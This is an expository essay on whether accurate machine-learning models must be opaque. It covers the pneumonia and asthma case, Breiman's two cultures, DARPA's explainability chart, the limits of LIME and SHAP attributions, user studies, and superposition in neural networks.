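# Predictive performance versus explainability in AI, and whether causal models can deliver both

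## Prediction, explanation and where the trade-off claim comes from

Machine learning means fitting models to data so that they can predict things, such as whether a patient will die of pneumonia, how much ozone there will be tomorrow, or which digit someone wrote on an envelope. Predictive performance is how close a model's outputs are to the truth on data not used to fit it. Explainability is harder to define, but it is roughly how far people can follow why the model gives its outputs, or can use the model to understand the thing it predicts.

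Many researchers hold that there is a trade-off between predictive performance and explainability. On this view, the best predictions require an opaque model, or black box, whose path from input to output people cannot follow even when they can see every parameter. Causal models, which represent cause and effect as well as correlation, are one proposed way to achieve both.

### How a learned predictor works

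A learned predictor is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. To train it, a program repeatedly runs the function on examples with known answers, measures the error with a loss function, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. For numerical answers, the usual loss is squared error, $(y-\hat{y})^2$, where $y$ is the true value and $\hat{y}$ is the prediction. For yes-or-no answers, the simplest loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct prediction.

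In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) built a small neural network with 63 inputs (age, blood pressure and so on), eight "hidden" units in the middle and one output. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a smooth curve. Training adjusted about 600 weights to bring the output closer to 0 for patients who lived and 1 for patients who died. This took 20,000 passes through the data and about 24 hours on a workstation of the time. Although all the weights could be printed out, Cooper and colleagues listed the network's black-box nature as a weakness, because it is hard to inspect a trained network and see what it has learned.

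A model with enough parameters can fit its training examples almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones, so researchers hold some data back and score the model there. The held-out score estimates the generalisation error, $E[L(Y, f(X))]$, which is the average loss of the model $f$ over all the new cases that the process behind the training data would produce. Test data from that process are in-distribution, and data from a changed process are out-of-distribution. A random slice of one database is always in-distribution, so a good score on it doesn't measure how well the model will do once the process changes.

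The choice of score also matters, because accuracy, the share of cases a model gets right, is misleading when one outcome is rare. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) trained sets of if-then rules to sort hospital patients with pneumonia into low and high risk. About 10% of the test patients died. The most accurate rule set was right 89.9% of the time, but it put 98.9% of patients in the low-risk group, so it barely separated them by risk. The clinicians wanted a death rate of no more than about 1% among patients marked low-risk. The best rule set that met this requirement had an accuracy of 44.6%.

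The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, avoids part of this problem. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the cut-off between "low" and "high" risk moves. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. If we pick one patient who died and one who lived, both at random, the AUC is the chance that the model gave the higher risk to the one who died. It depends only on how the model ranks patients, so a model can have a good AUC even when its predicted probabilities are far off.

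### Three aims

People who want "an explanation" from a model may want quite different things, and some of them only want a prediction.

A hospital planning its beds needs to know how many patients will become seriously ill, and any model that predicts this well will do, regardless of how it works internally. A doctor who asks why the model scored a particular patient as low-risk wants a model explanation, which shows which inputs led to the score and how the model combined them. A medical researcher who asks why such patients survive more often wants a domain explanation. That explanation is about lungs, drugs and hospital wards, and the model can at best provide evidence for it.

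Even when a model explanation is complete and correct, someone can infer a wrong domain explanation from it. The best-known example in the field is about asthma.

### The pneumonia case

In the mid-1990s, Cooper and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to find pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. They took the records of 14,199 patients from 78 US hospitals, trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of them and tested on the other 4,352. For each model, they selected the patients it rated most likely to survive and counted how many of those died. The models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other whether 10% or 60% of the patients were selected, so this comparison shows little sign of a trade-off between predictive performance and explainability.

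The version that became famous has a much wider gap. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) looked back on the project, which Rich Caruana had worked on. They report that on one dataset the neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. On the 14,199 patients, the networks' lead was only about 0.02.

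The larger gap may be misleading. The figures match those of Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, who trained on 1,601 patients, tested on 686, and predicted severe complications and certain intensive-care admissions as well as deaths. Their best neural network scored 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774. But if-then rules scored 0.851 and a version of naive Bayes, a very simple method, scored 0.854, and neither differed from the network by a statistically significant amount. Logistic regression had scored 0.828 with 1,200 training patients and then got worse with more data, possibly, they suggest, because of how they selected its variables. Most of the nine-point gap therefore seems to come from a problem with one logistic regression, which makes it a poor estimate of how much predictive performance is lost by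 using a readable model.

The case became famous for the rule-learning program's finding that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients, according to Caruana and colleagues. The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often. A model that scores asthmatics as low-risk would recommend sending them home without the care that had kept them alive.

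The team decided against trying the neural networks on patients. They reasoned that if the rules had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks had too. They knew several ways to repair that error, such as retraining without the asthma variable, but they could not find errors nobody had thought of. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got aggressive treatment, the network might have learned to treat pregnancy as protective. Logistic regression had made the same error about asthma, but the error was in a single weight, and someone could change its sign.

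No held-out test would have revealed this. The test patients had come through the same hospitals under the same care practices, so asthmatics did well there too, and a model that used the pattern scored better. The trouble would start with deployment, because using the model to decide who goes to hospital would change the process that produced its data. Cooper and colleagues had recognized this problem in 1997. All their patients were inpatients, so they had to assume that anyone with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, which is false for asthmatics. Cooper and colleagues pointed out that the ideal remedy, sending patients home or to hospital at random, would have been unethical.

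Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data on the 14,199 patients with a model that people can read. It adds up a separate curve for each input and a few heat maps for pairs of inputs, so a doctor can examine each one separately. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.846 for a random forest, both opaque, and 0.843 for logistic regression. They did not retrain a neural network, but according to a later conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the readable model performed as well as the best networks of the 1990s. The asthma effect was visible in the model, as were two that the original project had missed: chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps for the same reason.

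This is about as good as model explanation gets, but it is not a domain explanation. The authors warn against reading the curves causally, because the model is based on correlation and adding or removing inputs would change its curves. The asthma curve doesn't show the role of intensive care, which had to be supplied by people who knew how hospitals treat asthmatics. A causal model would have to represent the treatment as well as the disease.

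### Breiman's two cultures

The same 2015 paper opens by saying that modellers often have to trade off accuracy against intelligibility. The idea was already widespread by then. Its best-known early statement comes from Leo Breiman, a statistician who left academia for thirteen years of consulting before joining Berkeley. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), he divided his profession into two cultures.

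Statisticians in both cultures picture nature as a box that takes inputs $x$ and produces responses $y$. Those in the data-modelling culture, 98% of all statisticians by Breiman's estimate, assume a form for what happens inside, for instance that $y$ is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. They then estimate the weights and interpret them as facts about the world. Those in the algorithmic culture leave the inside of the box unknown and look for any function that predicts $y$ well on new data. Breiman named two goals for analysing data, to predict responses and to learn how nature links inputs to them. The second is close to domain explanation.

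Breiman objected that the data modeling culture drew conclusions about nature from models that nobody had checked for predictive accuracy. He granted it one advantage, the simplicity of its models. He called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma: "Simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors."

The evidence he offered is a comparison of decision trees with random forests. A decision tree is a flowchart of questions about the inputs that ends in a prediction. A random forest grows 50 or 100 trees, each with some randomness in how it picks its questions, and lets them vote. Breiman compared the two on ten datasets, and the forest won on all of them, by very different margins:

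| Dataset | Single tree, test error | Forest, test error |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |
| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |

Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. The error rates are measurements, but the interpretability grades are one expert's reasonable opinion. The comparison also covers only one way of growing trees, which Breiman had helped to invent. It shows that forests predict better than that kind of tree, but leaves open whether another readable model could have matched the forest. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, rejects the dilemma as a general rule.

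Breiman's answer to the dilemma was to aim for accuracy first and then work out why the model predicts well. He tried this on records of 155 hepatitis patients, of whom 32 had died. Predicting survival for everybody gives an error of 20.6%. Logistic regression reduced this to 17.4% and a random forest to 12.3%. To find out which inputs the forest relied on, he scrambled the values of one input at a time and measured how much the error rose. Two inputs stood out, and they were near-duplicates. Using either one alone gave an error of 14.3%. In the logistic regression, two different inputs had appeared important.

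He took this as proof that an opaque model can give better information about nature than a readable one. This is a fair argument against trusting the weights of a model that predicts badly. But scrambling an input measures how much the model's predictions depend on it, so the result still explains the model. Scrambling asthma in the pneumonia data would presumably raise the error too, and the reason would still be the intensive care that asthma patients received.

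### The DARPA chart

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, turned the trade-off into a picture. According to the retrospective *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), the agency planned a programme on explainable AI in 2015, and the research ran for four years, from 2017 to 2021. The goal was to let users of AI systems understand, trust and manage them better.

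The chart in Gunning's (2017) *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of slides from the programme's first year, plots families of models by learning performance and explainability. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, interpret it as showing that the best-performing methods, such as deep learning (neural networks with many layers), are often the least explainable, while the most explainable, such as decision trees, are often the least accurate.

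Neither document gives any data to support the chart. The slides label the horizontal axis "Explainability (notional)". Gunning and Aha call the whole graph notional and say there "seems to be an inherent tension" between performance and explainability. They cite no experiment to support the position of any model family. Such evidence would have been hard to get because, by their account, there is no automatic measure of explainability, and researchers have to test it on people by measuring users' satisfaction, understanding of the system and success at a task. The programme's first formal tests of that kind took place in late 2018, a year after the slides. They were meant to compare how users did with and without explanations, so they would not have supplied the chart's missing data.

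DARPA used the chart to motivate a programme that aimed to overcome the trade-off. But a chart like this is easy to reuse without the word "notional".

The programme's plans also include causal models, which Gunning and Aha list among the interpretable models that might keep performance high. One team, led by the company Charles River Analytics, built causal models of neural networks. It added and removed concepts in a network's input, recorded how the output changed, and presented the result to the user as a narrative. This work used causal methods to explain a model, whereas a causal model of pneumonia, asthma and intensive care would describe what happens in the hospital.

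The trade-off claim has a long history, and its two most famous points have rather thin support, but it could still be true. Researchers need to measure whether the trade-off is real, and the answer may differ between hospital records and photographs. If some of it is real, the next question is whether a model that represents causes can predict as well as an opaque one and also explain why the asthmatics lived.

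## What makes a model explainable

Measuring a trade-off between predictive performance and explainability requires a measure of each. Scores on held-out data measure predictive performance, but explainability has no agreed measure, and people use the word for several different things. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that researchers often called a model interpretable without saying what they meant. Lipton split the idea into narrower properties and asked anyone who calls a model interpretable to say which property they mean.

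### Three kinds of transparency

Lipton calls a model transparent if people can understand how it works. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes intuitive sense by itself. Algorithmic transparency means that we understand the training procedure well enough to know, for example, that it will settle on a single solution.

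Researchers usually count decision trees, linear models and generalised additive models as readable. The readable pneumonia model of 2015 was a generalised additive model, or GAM, with one curve per input, $f(x) = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots$, plus some terms for pairs. Here is how an example of each does:

| | Simulatable | Decomposable | Algorithmically transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with ten questions | Yes, in ten steps at most | Yes, if it asks about plain things like blood pressure | Partly: the usual method adds one question at a time and can miss the best tree |
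| Linear model with 5,000 inputs | No | Only on paper | Yes, given enough data: squared error has a single lowest point |
| GAM | Only with a handful of inputs | Mostly | Depends on the method for fitting the curves |

At ten seconds per multiplication, one prediction from the linear model would take a person about 14 hours. Its weights look easier, since there is one per input and each seems to give the strength of an association. But a weight also depends on which other inputs are in the model. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk could be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. (Old people get more vaccinations and may also be more vulnerable to flu.)

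A simple type of model can still be unreadable. A decision tree with 20 yes-or-no questions along every path has about a million end points. A reader can follow one patient's path but can't take in the whole tree. The 1997 pneumonia network had about 600 weights, so it needs far less arithmetic than the linear model with 5,000, although its hidden units have no obvious meaning. Lipton adds that linear models often need heavily processed inputs to match deep networks, and those inputs no longer make intuitive sense. DARPA's chart gives each family of models one position on the explainability axis, but the right position depends on the model's size and inputs.

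*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of readable models, limits the depth of its trees to keep them simulatable. Other researchers test how well people understand a model, though there is no standard protocol for this, according to *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020). Its survey showed people formulas and asked multiple-choice questions about them. Some questions tested simulatability by asking about the output, and others tested decomposability by asking what happens as one variable moves through a range. For neural networks, some researchers also count the parts that a task needs, which they call the task's circuit.

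### Explaining a model after training

People can read an inherently interpretable model directly, so the model is its own explanation. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished model. It might be a list of the most important inputs, a picture, a sentence, or a set of similar training examples. The method doesn't change the model or its predictive performance, which would make post-hoc explanation an easy way to avoid the trade-off between performance and explainability.

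An explanation can be wrong about the model it describes. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses actions in a game and a second model, trained on human players' explanations, puts the strategy into words. The second model's explanations may sound right without describing how the first model chose its actions.

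LIME and SHAP, two of the most popular post-hoc methods, produce attributions, meaning a number for each input that is supposed to show how much it contributed to one prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which works like this:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of a photograph.
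2. Make thousands of altered copies, removing a random selection of parts from each.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Fit a small linear model that predicts those outputs from which parts are present, giving more weight to copies that are close to the original.

The last step minimises

$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2,$$

where $f$ is the original model, $g$ is the linear one, $z'$ records which parts are present in the copy $z$, and the weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as $z$ gets further from the original input $x$. A limit on the number of parts in $g$ keeps the explanation short. With 5,000 copies, a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds to explain on a laptop, while a large image network took about ten minutes.

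Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a model that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. The words with the largest weights in one explanation included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. As in the asthma example, the problem was not visible in the held-out score, but here it was visible in a post-hoc explanation.

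SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows from game theory. Shapley values are a way of dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. Let $v(S)$ be the output we would expect from the model if we knew only the inputs in the set $S$. With $M$ inputs in total, input $i$ gets

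$$\phi_i=\sum_{S \not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The Shapley value of input $i$ is the change in the model's expected output when that input is revealed, averaged over every possible order of revealing the inputs one at a time.

Two inputs are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a model predicts these risks of death, and a quarter of patients fall in each group:

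| | Normal blood pressure | Low blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Under 80 | 2% | 10% |
| 80 or over | 6% | 30% |

We want to explain the 30% for an 85-year-old with low blood pressure. If we know nothing, the expected output is the average of all four numbers, 12%. Knowing only the age makes it 18%, and knowing only the blood pressure makes it 20%. Therefore

$$\phi_{\text{age}}=\tfrac12(18-12)+\tfrac12(30-20)=8,$$
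$$\phi_{\text{pressure}}=\tfrac12(20-12)+\tfrac12(30-18)=10.$$

Age gets 8 points and blood pressure 10, and together they account for the 18 points between this patient and the average.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that meet three conditions. The attributions must add up to the prediction, an absent input must get zero, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before to every combination of the other inputs. The exact calculation needs $v(S)$ for every subset $S$ of the inputs, which is more than a million subsets for 20 inputs. In practice people estimate the values, for example with a regression like LIME's, weighted so that it produces Shapley values.

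### Where attributions fail

LIME assumes that a straight line fits the model well near the input. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be too curved even there, so that no faithful explanation of this kind may exist, and they suggest reporting how well the line fits. The explanation also depends on which parts of the input LIME uses. A list of image patches can't explain why a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", because the colour is everywhere. The random copies also add noise, and Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, warn users not to overlook this noise.

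Correlated inputs are a harder problem that also affects SHAP. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk for patients aged 80 or over and 4% for everyone else. It also receives hair colour but doesn't use it. Half the patients are 80 or over, and they are exactly the ones with grey hair. Knowing that a patient has grey hair therefore raises the expected output from 12% to 20%, just as knowing that the patient is 80 or over does. SHAP splits this 8-point increase equally, attributing 4 points to age and 4 to the unused hair colour.

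The usual fix is to treat the inputs as independent. Then hair gets 0 and age gets 8, which correctly describes the model. But the calculation now runs the model on patients who don't appear in the data, such as 90-year-olds without grey hair, and a flexible model could output almost anything for them. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP without assuming independence and offer the assumption as a simplification. Their uniqueness proof doesn't show which version is better because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, it applies only after someone has chosen $v$.

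Suppose a user sees the attribution for one input to a flexible model, such as a neural network, and wants to know whether raising that input a little would raise the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the user cannot count on doing better than guessing at random.

The theorem covers methods with two properties. The attributions must add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline average, and if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's attribution must depend only on its own function. SHAP has both. So does Integrated Gradients, a popular method that adds up the model's slope along a path from a baseline input. Take any two local behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling", and any rule for telling them apart from the attribution. In the worst case over all models in the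 class,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1-\text{sensitivity},$$

where specificity is the chance of recognising a rising model and sensitivity the chance of recognising a falling one. A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, which is already the limit.

We can see why from a model that predicts risk from age alone. The attribution for age has to equal the prediction minus the average prediction. If a 60-year-old's predicted risk is 10% and the average is also 10%, age gets an attribution of zero, whether the risk curve is flat, rising or falling at 60. We can change the curve at other ages to produce any average we like without changing it near 60. The proof uses the same method for models with many inputs.

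This is a worst case, and the methods might do better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether each method could tell if raising a single input would raise the output, and if the output depended at all on that input near its current value. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. LIME and the model's plain slope did much better on some of the tables, but no method did on images.

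The 8 and the 10 in the example still correctly divide up 18 points, but most people who look at an attribution want to know whether changing an input would change the output. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. For questions like that, they recommend running the model many times on altered inputs. In one example with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of the models that respond to a small change, without false alarms, provided the output can't change faster than the inputs do. This approach treats an explanation as the answer to a what-if question, an idea central to causal models.

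### Tests on people

Even a perfectly faithful explanation has little value if people can't use it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear model. Some saw its weights and others saw only its predictions, and the model appeared to use either two inputs or eight. Everyone got the same prediction for each apartment, so only the presentation could make a difference.

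In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions. But they did not follow them more closely than people with the opaque eight-input version did, although following the model would have improved their estimates.

The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high. Surprisingly, people who could see the model's weights corrected this error less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model's, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, people who saw the weights again did worse, but not significantly so when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. This suggested to the researchers that the extra numbers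 had distracted people from the apartment itself.

I would not conclude from this that transparency is useless for finding errors.

The researchers designed the trap by reading the model's weights and seeing that it gave bathrooms too much weight, which they say would have been harder with an opaque model. Reading a model in advance, with time to think, differs from using it to price one apartment after another. The experiments also covered only one kind of model, one task and people without special training.

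In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) ran two studies, one with 168 people who worked in education and one with 168 who worked in real estate. The models predicted whether a student would fail or whether a house would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant used one readable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one random forest, with or without SHAP values. They had to predict the model's output for a given student or house and name the input that most affected the model's predictions overall.

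There was no statistically significant difference between the readable models and the forests on either task, and participants in both studies rated the readable models as more confusing. The tree did especially badly. In the housing study, 20 of the 76 people who saw it named the right input, compared with 75 of the 88 who saw the forest with SHAP. Many of those who saw the tree picked the question at the top instead.

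This is good evidence that a tree diagram doesn't by itself make a model explainable. It is weaker evidence that opaque models are just as explainable, because all participants also got an overview of how important each input was to the model. Even the forest without SHAP therefore came with a post-hoc explanation, which contained the answer to one of the two tasks. Each person did each task only once per model, so the studies could have missed a modest difference.

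In *Shaking up the dogma*, a draft paper on the philosophy of the trade-off, Grote and Buchholz are cautious about such experiments in general. Participants are usually not experts, have little at stake, and have never used the model before, so their confusion may wear off with practice. Bell and colleagues did at least recruit people from the relevant professions.

### From the model to the world

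An explanation can describe a model faithfully and still fail to explain the domain, as the asthma curve did. The general reason, according to Lipton, is that a model that learns associations may pick up a correlation between two variables that is caused by a third variable missing from the data.

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that the main limit on our understanding of a phenomenon is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to what it predicts. The model's complexity matters much less. One of Sullivan's examples is a network that recognises skin cancer from photographs. Nobody can follow its calculations, but dermatologists already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so the link is fairly secure. Another is a network that predicts people's sexual orientation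 from photographs of their faces. Its success might reflect biology, or grooming and the way people pose, and we can't tell which without further evidence.

On this account, opening the black box is not enough for a domain explanation. But Sullivan's argument may understate the need to open it, because we can't check the link between the model and the phenomenon without knowing what the model uses. If a skin-cancer network relied on something else in the photographs, such as a ruler that doctors tend to place beside suspicious moles, the evidence about moles would be irrelevant, and we would need a faithful explanation of the network to discover this.

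### When accuracy might be enough

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should not insist on explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium without fully knowing how it works. Theories about how treatments work have often turned out to be wrong. London concludes that carefully validating a model's accuracy can matter more than explaining how it reaches its outputs. Lipton similarly worries that demands for transparency may sometimes give in to institutional bias against new methods and prevent better care.

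The comparison with drugs sets a higher standard for models than it may seem to. In a drug trial, researchers give the drug to some patients and compare them with others, which tests what happens when doctors use it. A score on held-out data measures only how well a model predicts. The pneumonia models had good scores, yet following their predictions would have meant sending asthmatics home. London's argument is convincing for a model that has been tested in a trial of the decisions it would change, but much less so for one that has only a high AUC.

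In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and argues that people should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of adding post-hoc explanations to opaque ones. If an interpretable model predicts equally well, there seems to be little reason to risk an unfaithful explanation. Babic and Cohen (2023), writing in a law review, agree about post-hoc explanation, which they call "fool's gold". But they think interpretable models are sometimes less accurate, in medicine and elsewhere, and that people should acknowledge this openly.

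Grote and Buchholz try to say when each side is right. They point out that nobody has proved that the trade-off exists. They argue that a trade-off requires two things: it must be impossible to have both accuracy and interpretability, and the choice between them must be hard. Often one of these conditions fails. With structured data and meaningful inputs, a readable model may match the best opaque one. In other cases one goal clearly matters more. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists can treat its predictions as hypotheses and test them in the laboratory, so for now it makes sense to choose the most accurate model and leave understanding for later.

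For medical images, Grote and Buchholz suggest, as a compromise, a neural network that compares parts of a new image with typical examples it has learned and shows which parts matched. One such network for mammograms came close to the best accuracy. The network is not simple, and they admit that calling it interpretable changes the meaning of the word, which here means that the network's reasoning resembles a doctor's.

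They present all this as a way to choose without moral judgements. That seems too optimistic. The AlphaFold case is easy partly because a wrong prediction does little harm before someone catches it. A hospital that sends a pneumonia patient home cannot check its decision in a laboratory, and it may learn of a mistake only when the patient gets worse.

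## Why accurate learned models are often opaque

The mammogram network's designers built it to show which parts of an image matched. Most trained networks have no structure for doing this. This opacity has several causes, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

### Training only measures error

The training loss depends only on a model's outputs, so an interpretable model and an opaque one have the same loss if their outputs are the same. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

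Suppose part of a model computes two quantities, a patient's frailty $a$ and the severity of the infection $b$, and outputs $3a+b$. It could instead compute $a+b$ and $a-b$ and output $2(a+b)+(a-b)$, which is the same number. The loss would also be the same, but a doctor who looked inside the model would find two quantities with no obvious meaning. Infinitely many other mixtures give the same output.

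Networks aren't completely free to mix quantities. Each hidden unit, or neuron, applies a nonlinear function to the weighted sum of its inputs, so it matters which quantities go into which neuron. This can make neurons correspond to meaningful quantities, but only where that lowers the error. Nothing in ordinary training encourages simple structure, but developers can add a preference for it, as OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* does with networks that have few connections.

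People also tend to train models for tasks that nobody knows how to program. Chris Olah, who has led research on the inner workings of neural networks at OpenAI and Anthropic, makes this point in *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. No one can write a program that classifies photographs well, but we can train a network to do it, so there is no human-written version to compare the network with.

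### Interactions multiply

Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the other. In the SHAP example, low blood pressure raised the risk of death by 8 points for patients under 80 and by 24 points for older ones. A model that adds up one curve per input can't represent this without an extra term for the pair. If it lacks that term and fits the other three groups exactly, it predicts a 14% risk for older patients with low blood pressure, when the true figure is 30%.

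With 100 inputs, the number of possible terms grows quickly:

| Inputs in each term | Possible terms |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 4,950 |
| 3 | 161,700 |
| 4 | 3,921,225 |

At one minute per chart, reading all the pairs would take about two working weeks, and reading all the triples would take more than a year.

A network can represent interactions between inputs without a separate parameter for each one. For example, squaring a weighted sum of 100 inputs, $(w_1x_1+\dots+w_{100}x_{100})^2$, produces a term for each of the 4,950 pairs of inputs using only 100 weights. The nonlinear function inside a neuron has a similar effect. A network can therefore easily compute many interactions that a person would find hard to read.

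How many interactions between inputs a model needs to be accurate depends on the problem. The readable pneumonia model needed only a few interacting pairs to match a random forest, and many noisy problems don't need a complex model. In photographs, however, nearly all the information is in how the pixels combine. The brightness of one pixel is almost no help in telling whether the picture shows a dog, and a colour image with 224 pixels on each side has 150,528 inputs, which form about 11 billion pairs.

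### More features than neurons

Many neurons in neural networks are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things, not to the single concept researchers had hoped for. A well-known one, in an image network called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation has been superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions to put them in. (A feature is a property of the input, such as "contains a car".) Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in tiny networks. One of them squeezes five features into two numbers and then has to restore all five:

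$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Here $x$ holds the five features, $h$ holds the two numbers, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. We can picture $W$ as five arrows in a plane, one per feature. The network reads a feature back by measuring how far the point $h$ lies along that feature's arrow.

If the five features are usually present, the network learns directions at right angles for the two most important ones and drops the other three. If each feature is absent about 90% of the time, the network keeps all five, and their directions point to the corners of a pentagon.

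For example, suppose each feature is either 0 or 1 and only feature 1 is present. The reading along its own arrow is 1. The readings are 0.31 along the two neighbouring arrows, which are 72 degrees away, and −0.81 along the two far ones. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero leaves 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the rest. Making the arrows slightly longer raises the 0.69 to 1.

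The method fails when features 1 and 3 are present together. They partly cancel, so both disappear from the output, and feature 2, which lies between them, shows up at 0.45 although it is absent. But this is rare. If each feature is present 10% of the time, independently of the others, only 8% of inputs contain two or more features. By comparison, a network that stored just two features would lose information on 27% of inputs.

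Suppose we try to interpret each of the two hidden numbers as a neuron. If one arrow lies along the first neuron's axis, that neuron responds to all five features and the second responds to four. Neither neuron has a simple meaning, although the network as a whole does something simple. However, *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) shows that in another toy model the most important features each get a dimension of their own, while the least important may get none.

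Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks but were much less sure that the geometry would. Their work encouraged researchers to train sparse autoencoders instead of reading neurons directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first one's activity as a much longer list of features, with only a few active at a time. This has produced millions of features, many easier to interpret than neurons, but researchers who use them are studying an approximation of the original network.

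Work from 2025 and 2026 makes the case for superposition look weaker. Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They point out that sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, and that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) goes further. Its author, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, helped find the original examples and now thinks he misread them. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim That AI Models May Be Easier* (2026), he argues that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata suggests that neurons mostly start with one concept and expand to related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy",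 and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think the combination was arbitrary. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases. About 90% of these cases had one main function, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

These figures depend on what counts as one job. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron that is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the Gospel writer John. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it has one job if judged by its effect, which is making the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

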